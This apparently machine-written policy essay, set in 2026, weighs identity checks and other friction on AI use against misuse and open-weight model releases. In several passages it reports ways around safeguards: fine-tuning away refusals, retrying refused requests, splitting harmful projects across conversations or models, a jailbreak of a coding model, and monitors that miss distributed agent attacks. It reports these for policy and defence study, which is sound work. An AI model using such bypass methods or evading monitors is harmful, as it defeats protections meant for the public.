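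Open models also put pressure on rivals' prices. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, says OpenAI and Anthropic face cheaper competitors that customers can host and customise themselves. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the cost of running a long simulated cyberattack. One run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. A company that can't yet sell the best model may lose little by giving its own away, and it may take customers from the leaders.

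Outsiders do some of the engineering too. The download page for GLM-5.3, a later model from the Chinese company Z.ai, lists 37 compressed versions, which need less memory, and three that someone has trained further.

China's national policy also favours publication. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for the country to encourage open source, but also for security and "controllability". Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance these goals.

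A registration form works against nearly all of these aims. A curious programmer who has to wait for approval may try a different model. A hosting company can't easily sell access if each customer must first apply to the developer, and someone who improves the model can't freely share the result. The form also gives little protection, since anyone approved can share the file.

In 2023, researchers had to apply for access to Meta's first Llama model, and Meta decided case by case. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted the weights online. Meta released the next version under a licence that let most companies use it commercially.

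Moonshot does restrict one group, businesses that sell access to hosted models. Under a licence clause that Willison (2026) quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, such a business must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. The clause covers the companies most able to take Moonshot's revenue, whatever their customers do with the model, so Moonshot evidently accepts some friction when it stands to earn money from it.

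### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and sell them. The smaller model can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the safeguards built into the models. The company filtered hazardous material, especially about biology, out of the training data and trained both models to refuse harmful requests. In tests with known jailbreaks, they avoided unsafe answers at least 96% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's hosted model o4-mini. OpenAI warned businesses that they might have to add their own safeguards to match the protection in its hosted products.

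Before releasing the larger model, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which assumed an attacker with expert skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The researchers trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, with little or no loss of general ability.

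They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. The biology version learned to search the web more effectively and practised on specialist material, including laboratory procedures with deliberate errors. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused. But it beat OpenAI's o3 on only one of the company's four main biology tests, by one point, and did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had already judged o3 below the level it calls "High", at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

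Training on 264 puzzles from security competitions hardly improved the hacking version. In simulated networks, it never completed an attack without hints, and neither did o3. The original model had never refused a task in the hacking tests, so an attacker had no refusals to remove.

The data filter seems to have contributed little. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. After the same training to remove refusals, the two models did about equally well on biology. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the filter's effect. Wallace and colleagues also didn't try training gpt-oss on the documents OpenAI had removed, which a real attacker might do.

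OpenAI could justify the release mainly because gpt-oss was not capable enough to be very dangerous and other open models were nearly as good at biology. Neither reason will necessarily hold for later models. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could gradually reach a dangerous level. If every developer compares its model only with the open models already available, no single release will seem to add much risk.

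### The leading open models of 2026

By September 2026, most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). In government tests, their safeguards did little to prevent hacking.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 on 30 openly malicious requests. The model refused most of them, even when the testers added a public jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to turn known vulnerabilities into exploits. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than the other Chinese models. Z.ai had published no safeguard test results. CAISI ran the model on its own servers, so it did not measure any extra safeguards in Z.ai's hosted service.

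The results for other Chinese models were similar. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Chinese developers may have kept refusals weak to avoid annoying programmers and security workers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. They may also have seen little point in training refusals that anyone could remove. Either reason would produce the same test results.

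Z.ai added temporary friction for GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks in August because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Only selected security partners had access during that time. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, contrasts this delay with the lasting registration requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic impose for their strongest security models.

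Two weeks may be enough to fix some flaws, but many organisations take longer to install a fix. Z.ai also promoted the model's ability to exploit flaws, which had made it cautious. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model more than doubled its predecessor's scores on exploitation tests. The page recorded 410,074 downloads in a month.

Developers of biological models have relied more on filtering. Evo 2's developers trained it on DNA but left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Most biologists would notice no friction, though virologists might find the model less useful. Maiwald and colleagues cite another team that improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by training it on the missing genomes. Nobody knows how capable the model would have been without the filter, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability the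 team restored.

### How far open models lag behind

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's own hacking index. In May, Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of four months in general ability.

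Estimates of how far open models trail the frontier depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public questions, which would make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

A model months behind the leading ones can still be dangerous. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers a clue to the flaw. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

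The short lag between closed and open models weakens the case for lasting friction at closed developers. In the earlier worked example, the identity check was worthwhile for a developer that counted all the harm, unless most of the misuse moved elsewhere. If attackers have no alternative until an open model catches up after six months, that developer should impose the check at launch and drop it six months later.

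Open models also give legitimate users an alternative when a closed model refuses their requests. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, suffered a break-in involving OpenAI's models in July 2026. It used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests for help, according to Axios. So as open models improve, a restriction on a closed model drives away more customers and prevents less harm.

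But closed developers keep releasing stronger models, so for a few months no open model can match their newest abilities. AISI describes this lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems. A developer could restrict each new ability at launch, give defenders early access and relax the restriction as open models catch up.

Open models may also fall further behind. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI did not predict whether open models would soon make similar ones. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on AISI's simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

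### What openness gives users, and what it takes away

A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to an AI company. A business can keep using the same version for years, while customers of Fable 5 lost access overnight in June 2026. Researchers can study the model's internal workings, as one of AISI's teams does. Toh and Jain add that outsiders can adapt open models to languages that large companies neglect.

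Openness also makes people less dependent on a few companies. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* argues that activists need open models to resist authoritarian governments. An identity check could be dangerous for an activist as well as inconvenient, because the government might obtain the records.

The main objection to publishing weights is that nobody can reverse it, whereas a developer that has kept its weights private can always publish them later. This is a good argument for waiting when a model's dangers are uncertain, but a weaker one for never publishing.

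The two sides also disagree about whether open models help defenders more than attackers. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic from an AI safety group, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face's experience somewhat supports Delangue, but the company needed an open model partly because closed ones would not help. Giving defenders better access to closed models would have reduced that need.

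Some of the companies in this debate have money at stake. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August 2026 about open models with leading hacking skills, and those models also compete with OpenAI's products. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Nvidia, which makes the chips that many open models run on, opposed blanket bans, as did Anthropic, even though it competes with those models. The US government has a voluntary review for new frontier models, but it reportedly exempts American open-weight models (Hess, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, 2026).

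### Where someone else could check

Few people can run the largest open models at home. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so most users will pay a hosting company to run the model. The host can use the same safeguards as a developer that serves its own model.

Competition makes this difficult for a host that acts alone. Willison found seven providers already offering K3 on 27 July, most at Moonshot's own price. Their customers can switch provider and keep the same model, so a host that asked for a passport would probably lose a larger share of its users than OpenAI or Anthropic would if they did the same.

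A developer could require every host to add the same safeguards. Moonshot's licence gives it some power to do this because large hosts, though not smaller ones, need its agreement. Z.ai has no such power over GLM-5.3, since the MIT licence already lets anyone host it. Even a rule that covered every host would miss people who run a model privately, which is easy with one as small as gpt-oss-20b.

Model repositories such as Hugging Face could also apply safeguards. A repository could verify people's identity before they download a powerful model, and remove versions that no longer refuse harmful requests. But it can't monitor what people do with a model afterwards, and a single download by a hosting company may serve thousands of users. People can also upload the model elsewhere under another name. Toh and Jain point out that repositories hold millions of models, many of them modified from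 a much smaller number of originals, and that each new upload makes it harder to tell who is responsible.

Cloud providers rent computers to people who want to run a model privately but lack the hardware. They know who pays and how much computing each customer uses, and governments could require them to verify customers' identities. A provider might notice a very large hacking operation because of how much computing it uses, but would not notice someone training away a model's refusals, because that costs less than $200 and looks like a student's project. Providers that respect their customers' privacy also don't read the requests those customers send to their own copies of a model.

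People who own enough hardware avoid all of these checks, and the amount of hardware needed to run a model of a given ability is falling. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the performance of the best AI within a year. Checks on rented computers may therefore delay private misuse of a new ability by only about a year.

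## What a model cannot tell from a request: the person, the purpose and the pattern

A developer that serves its own model receives every request and can check each one for dangerous content. But it has to guess who is asking, what they will do with the answer and what else they have asked for, perhaps from another company's model. Some attackers exploit this by making requests that a legitimate specialist would also make. Others divide a harmful project into harmless-looking parts, come back under a new name after a ban, or use an account that nobody can connect to them.

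An identity check supplies some of the missing information, but it would have prevented some of these cases and not others.

### The same request from different people

A researcher used Claude to compile an atlas of toxins from venomous animals and to build software that optimised them. The stated aim was to find new painkillers and antidepressants, but the atlas also covered molecules that paralyse. The work was part of a state-supported programme in a place where international assessments had raised concerns about this class of toxin.

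*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes the case. Anthropic designed its biology classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, so the classifier let most of the work through, as intended. The company concluded that a classifier can't allow the good uses of such research while preventing the bad ones, because experts' requests don't reliably reveal their intentions. It eventually banned the account for connecting from a region Anthropic does not serve.

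In another case, the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. Similar research could lead to better vaccines, but Anthropic's investigators became more concerned because the application appeared to come from civilians and placed the work at a military research institute. Verifying where each user worked would give reviewers this information from the start.

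Even an honest applicant may not know what the work is for. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science. They could have passed an identity check and described their purpose sincerely.

In computer security, the same person may be both defender and attacker. Anthropic investigated suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding money not to publish it. One claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had also broken into and extorted. Someone with a record of paid bug reports would look like a good candidate for a programme that gives security researchers fewer refusals. An identity check can establish who that person is, but not whether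 they have permission to test a particular system today.

### Harmless parts of a harmful project

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) were early to demonstrate that an attacker can get help with a harmful project without making a harmful request to a well-protected model. They assumed the attacker has a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that rarely refuses but isn't very capable. The attacker gives the difficult, harmless work to the strong model and the easy, harmful work to the weak one.

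One of their tests had 300 tasks, each requiring a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the strong model, completed none alone, and the open-weight Llama 2 70B completed about 3% at best. Together they completed 43%. Another open model, Mistral 7B, completed about 24% alone and 50% with Claude's help. GPT-4 graded the programs, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the differences are large.

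Claude wrote only ordinary, secure code in these combinations, so a perfect classifier would have found nothing to block. An identity check would not have helped much either, because Anthropic would have learned the name of someone who asked for a normal program, while the harmful step took place on a model that the attacker could run privately.

Splitting up a project can also work when all the requests go to a single model. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested nine models on two projects, a petrol bomb and a phishing kit, which tricks people into giving away their passwords. The average success rate was 18.7% when they made the requests in one message, 26% when they spread the same requests over several messages in one conversation, and 37.4% when they used separate conversations. Another model judged the results and counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half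 of the necessary components. Splitting the work made little difference with two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

In 2025, attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against thirty targets around the world. They divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work, and Anthropic identified it by combining evidence from separate sessions. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives a less technical example, in which people seeking remote jobs under fake identities asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as millions of honest applicants do.

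A buyer for Russian government and defence customers used Claude to look up suppliers, compare prices and prepare tender documents. Anthropic wrote that each request seemed "individually mundane". But the buyer also used Claude to write briefings that openly described how to evade European trade controls, which a more careful buyer would have written without Claude.

Attackers may also split an operation between different companies' models. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it was increasingly finding attackers who used several models, and its February 2026 report again described actors who switched models at different stages of an operation. In one scheme that Anthropic found, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as human users. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these fake users talked to at least 25,000 real people. A different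 company's model suggested replies for paid workers, and another model produced profile images. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, so no single conversation revealed the fraud.

An identity check would help most when all the parts go to one company. If the attacker has to use the same verified name every time, the company can at least look at the requests together. If the attacker uses three companies, each may see a verified customer doing a third of the work, unless the companies share information about their customers.

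### Banned users who return

In October 2024, OpenAI exposed a covert propaganda operation of Russian origin that it called "Stop News". A year later, OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reported that the operation had returned with new accounts, this time to produce material aimed at Africa and Britain. It was also trying to use other companies' AI tools to make videos.

The group behind the chikungunya application returned much faster. It had reached Claude through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the networks that had carried the traffic. The operator was back within days and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform also began sending biology questions to more permissive models when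 Claude would probably refuse them.

An identity check should work well against banned users who return, because a new email address is much easier to get than a new passport. It would work less well against an organisation, which could register a different employee after each ban. OpenAI thought a marketing company probably ran Stop News, for example.

A more serious case came to light after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. According to DW, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then took her own life. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police. OpenAI told Canada's AI minister in a letter that she had used a second account. The company had a system for detecting banned users who came back, but discovered this account only after her name became public.

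If OpenAI had verified the identity behind both accounts, it could have matched them by name without waiting for the news. It is much less clear that this would have prevented the shooting, since OpenAI had already found the first account and decided not to report it. OpenAI promised to get better at detecting returning users and to review the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence. An identity check can't show that a first-time offender is dangerous, because there is no earlier ban to match.

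### Misuse under someone else's name

A program that uses Claude sends an API key, a secret code that works like a password and identifies the customer to bill. In spring 2026, a French-speaking attacker used only keys stolen from customers to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The attacker got into at least 14 of 42 targets. To Anthropic, the requests seemed to come from the keys' owners, and the attacker mixed them with the owners' normal traffic.

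Anthropic would not have prevented the campaign by verifying all of those owners. Identity checks at sign-up don't protect a customer who later leaves a key exposed on a public website. They may make a stolen key more valuable if verified customers can use abilities that others can't. One Russian-speaking group stole an AI vendor's keys and then tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. The group failed, but an employee of an organisation approved to use such a model could misuse it without stealing a key.

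Resellers cause a similar problem. Anthropic found that someone had used Claude Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application in about an hour, for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. That person was one of more than a dozen unrelated customers using the same account through a reseller, so an identity check on the account would at best have identified the reseller.

Developers can often only partly identify who was responsible. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably operated from China, where OpenAI does not offer its models. The users connected through VPNs. OpenAI judged that one group probably worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients. The other group's requests resembled those of people in China's public security system, but OpenAI could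 not establish which institution the users belonged to.

An identity check might have identified these users, or at least made them find documents from another country. Intelligence services could get such documents more easily than most people could, since they can recruit someone abroad or have their own government issue papers. An identity check is probably better at adding expense for a state-backed group and leaving evidence than at keeping the group out.

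Developers catch many attackers without knowing their names. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It had banned others too, but included only the cases with enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques thoroughly.

### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax.

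That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Many of the requests also looked innocent. Anthropic's example is an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and explain the reasoning behind each conclusion. It looked suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

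Anthropic linked the accounts through shared payment methods, synchronised timing, internet addresses and other technical data. It attributed the campaigns to particular companies partly because some of the data matched the public profiles of their staff, and other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Banning accounts one at a time worked poorly. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed distillation with other customers' requests and replaced the accounts that Anthropic closed.

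Anthropic's September report described further campaigns, some of them much larger. The table gives the company's figures.

| Developer accused | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
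| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |

Anthropic says that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check the account data behind its figures.

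An identity check would probably help more against a network of accounts than against a single attacker. Someone with one stolen passport can open one account, but a network would need 20,000 identities to open 20,000 accounts. With fewer identities, it would have to use fewer accounts, and each would attract more attention. The network could still buy verified accounts from real people or use stolen keys.

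Anthropic has added some checks of this kind. It strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most often. It may also require identification when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail to provide it. Distillation directly threatens Anthropic's business, so the share of harm that the developer bears (s in the earlier formula) is much higher than for an attack on a hospital. Anthropic therefore has a strong commercial reason to check suspicious accounts, although it also argues that distilled models are dangerous because they lack Claude's safeguards.

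The report also contains unusually direct evidence that safeguards on one model can push people to another. Zhipu's researchers first tried to collect Fable 5's answers on cybersecurity, but Anthropic's safeguards made the answers less useful. The researchers then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

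### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted partners. Three days later, it received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and covered its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

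The letter cited national security but gave no details. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

This was another dual-use request, and Anthropic argued that it was harmless. Anthropic later tested the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all of those tested could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. The government evidently considered the bypass more serious than Anthropic did.

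Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. It objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported disbelief among policy experts and people in the industry. Some thought the administration was punishing Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought the company had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were, since a government would eventually believe it.

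If Anthropic had already checked its users' passports, it might have kept Fable running for some Americans. But some identity documents, such as an ordinary American driving licence, don't show nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that people also reach models through their employers' internal tools and through software agents that act for them. Anthropic might know that an American company holds the account without knowing which of the company's engineers are Canadian. To comply, it would have needed its business customers to check their own staff and block some of them.

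An identity check would not have addressed the government's original concern either. The people who found the bypass worked for Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, and would presumably have passed any reasonable check.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks working with the government and Amazon. On 26 June, the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available to users worldwide the next day. The government's order had restricted who could use the model, but it ended with a new classifier that examined what users asked. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

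The outcome moved friction from foreigners to programmers. Anthropic also avoided having to ask hundreds of millions of people for their nationality, which would have driven away far more customers than some extra false positives.

### Watching accounts over time

A developer can look for patterns without asking users for anything, and most people would never notice. It stores their requests and the model's answers, then searches them for signs of misuse that no single conversation would reveal.

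Some customers care a great deal about data retention. In its June statement, Anthropic said that its rule of keeping Fable traffic for 30 days "carries real costs for us with customers". A hospital or law firm may have promised its own clients that nobody else will keep their information, and a bank may not want a supplier to hold a copy of its code. Developers especially want to keep customers like these, so retention can be expensive even if it bothers very few people. That may be why Anthropic later exempted eligible businesses from the rule.

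Exemptions from data retention can also protect attackers. The platform behind the chikungunya application used a service that promised not to retain data, which hid its users' requests from Anthropic. After the ban in May, those users kept using Claude through partners that made the same promise. Anthropic concluded that offering advanced biological abilities requires both data retention and information about users' accounts and institutions.

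When Anthropic has the data, it can search a large amount of activity at once. In one review of 30 days of traffic associated with hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have served military purposes. The investigators still had to judge the purpose of the work, but they had a month of evidence rather than a single request.

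Thirty days may be too short for a patient attacker, who could ask for one component every few weeks. Isak and Dressman propose a detector that could keep a shorter record. For each type of attack, experts list the components it requires, such as a fake login page and code for sending emails. After each conversation, the detector records which components the user obtained. If C₁ to Cₙ are the sets of components from n conversations and R is the set needed for an attack, the user's progress is

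|(C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ) ∩ R| / |R|

The detector keeps a list of the attack components a user has obtained, and flags the user once the fraction obtained reaches a chosen threshold. If an attack needs five components and the threshold is 60%, the detector flags a user who has obtained three, even if hundreds of harmless conversations came in between, because harmless conversations never remove anything from the list. A developer could perhaps keep this list for years but delete the conversations, which would trouble privacy-conscious customers less.

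An honest web designer also builds login pages and sends emails, so the threshold creates the same false-positive problem as a classifier's. The method also fails if the attacker uses a different account for each component. Isak and Dressman assumed attackers would not do this, but many of those in Anthropic's reports did.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tried to detect an attack spread over several accounts. They first built a test attack in which an open-weight model planned the work and gave pieces of it to agents running on a stronger model. A standard monitor, which read one agent's work at a time, caught this attack only a fifth as often as earlier kinds.

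The researchers' improved monitor gives each new request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from all users. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious material, a language model reads the most relevant parts together to judge whether they belong to one attack. The monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier than the standard one and caused negligible delay for about 99% of traffic, so it would add almost no friction if it worked as well in practice. But the researchers tested it with at most 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, far fewer than a large AI service handles, and its advantage narrowed as the harmless traffic grew.

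Even an ideal monitor cannot distinguish between cases in which the accounts and requests look exactly the same. Three accounts that each ask for one component of an attack may belong to three strangers with ordinary jobs or to one attacker who will combine the answers at home. If the developer can see no difference between the two cases, it has to treat them the same way, and must either give the attacker the components or turn away the strangers.

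*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a mathematical analysis that a monitor relying on requests and account data alone can't reliably stop attackers who keep trying from accounts the developer can't connect, unless it also blocks many legitimate users. The developer needs something more, such as a reliable way to link accounts to the same person, control over how people use the answers, or a fee or other hurdle for creating each new identity, which honest new customers would face too.

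## Identity checks on AI users

A developer that suspects that one person holds three accounts can ask each account holder for a passport. OpenAI began asking some programmers for identity documents in April 2025, and Anthropic began asking some Claude users a year later. Both use Persona, a San Francisco company that checks identities for other businesses.

### From the prompt to the decision

In *Identity verification on Claude*, a help page, Anthropic tells users that they may see a prompt to verify their identity when they try to use "certain capabilities", during "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. OpenAI may require a check before it unlocks particular models, features or programmes, according to its *API Organization Verification*.

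The user then photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card. Both companies reject photocopies, screenshots and digital identity cards, presumably because an image file is easier to edit than a physical document. An organisation may also have to give its legal name, address and registration number.

Next, the user may have to take a live selfie. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (2026) explains that the system turns the selfie into a template of the face's geometry and compares it with the document. Balakirev's report for a Russian state broadcaster, *Нейросеть Claude начала блокировать аккаунты россиян после верификации* (2026), adds that Claude users had to turn their heads for the camera, which makes it harder to pass the check with somebody else's photograph. They could not use Claude until they had finished.

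The vendor may also check the applicant against lists. OpenAI's review of a business can include official registration or tax records and "compliance or risk screening". The newsletter Savvymonk reported that code Persona had left exposed showed 269 separate checks, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for bad press. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, denied that the company had any surveillance role. The code shows which checks Persona can run, but not which ones OpenAI or Anthropic ordered.

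Persona keeps the images of the document and the face. Anthropic decides how long Persona may keep them, though its help page gives no time limit. Anthropic's staff can view the records through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but Anthropic says it does not copy the images.

If the check fails, Anthropic allows several attempts and then offers a help form. OpenAI's staff cannot override a result or explain a particular decision, and only some users can retry or appeal. People who fail keep the access they already had.

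### A confirmed identity can still lead to a ban

An identity check establishes that the person holding the phone is the person on the document, but the developer still needs a rule about whom to admit. OpenAI tells customers that verification is only "one part of access eligibility" and that some models or features require a separate review.

Some Claude users passed the first step but apparently failed the second. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from people who lost their accounts immediately after uploading a Russian passport. One was a paying customer on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available. Others lived in Georgia and Armenia.

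Anthropic's published rules exclude people who are physically in an unsupported region, such as Russia or China, but do not mention nationality. As Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a 'new' Claude AI ban* (2026) explains, they also exclude companies registered in or controlled from such a region, and the employees of companies registered there, wherever those employees are.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some people who showed Chinese passports lost their accounts and others kept them, which suggests that the passport was not always decisive. A banned user in Georgia received a letter saying that automated systems had found many "signals" of rule-breaking on the account and that staff had confirmed them. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints, so it is unclear whether the passport caused these bans or was only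 the last of several signals.

Deciding whom to admit is even harder when the worry is misuse, because a passport does not show what someone's work is for. Developers ask about that separately in their programmes for verified specialists.

### OpenAI's organisation verification

OpenAI introduced an identity check for organisations that use its API, the connection through which other companies' software sends requests to its models. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts* (2025), someone had to present a government document from a supported country, and each document could verify one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI has since tightened this limit to one account or organisation per person.

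The company said that a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage rules, and that the check would reduce unsafe use while keeping advanced models available to everyone else. It did not tell IT Brew which threats it had in mind. Three months earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Microsoft's security researchers saw people they linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

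Many programmers concluded that verification was really aimed at distillation. In *We need to talk about org verification*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the first poster listed the reasoning model o3, summaries of the models' reasoning, and a new image generator as features that verification unlocked. Reasoning summaries are useful for training a rival model, and an extortionist would have little obvious use for them. But an image generator can produce fake photographs of real people, so the list also fits OpenAI's stated concern about misuse.

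The poster argued that a company as determined as DeepSeek could pay other people to complete the check or use stolen accounts. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that the check was a "baby step". Criminals can hijack a machine that has already logged in, so she wanted companies to watch for abnormal behaviour as well.

Other programmers in the thread objected to handing over a face scan for an ordinary business service. One had paid a year in advance for a chatbot product built on OpenAI's models and was now limited to the older GPT-4 models. Another suggested limiting the number of requests instead. Some planned to use a competitor, and one considered paying an intermediary for access to GPT-5, which would have left OpenAI with less information about the user than before. One participant defended the company, saying its models were valuable and people abused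 them.

### Anthropic's selective checks

Anthropic published its help page in April 2026, but most of the protest came in June, when the company announced a new privacy policy. The policy took effect on 8 July and added a category called "Verification Data", which includes identity documents, selfies and face templates. The practice had changed little. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, a user's comparison of two copies of the help page, shows that Anthropic altered almost nothing except the instructions for appeals.

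According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the checks applied only to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave those users a way to appeal. Another employee denied that the checks were connected to the government order that had shut down Fable 5 earlier that month.

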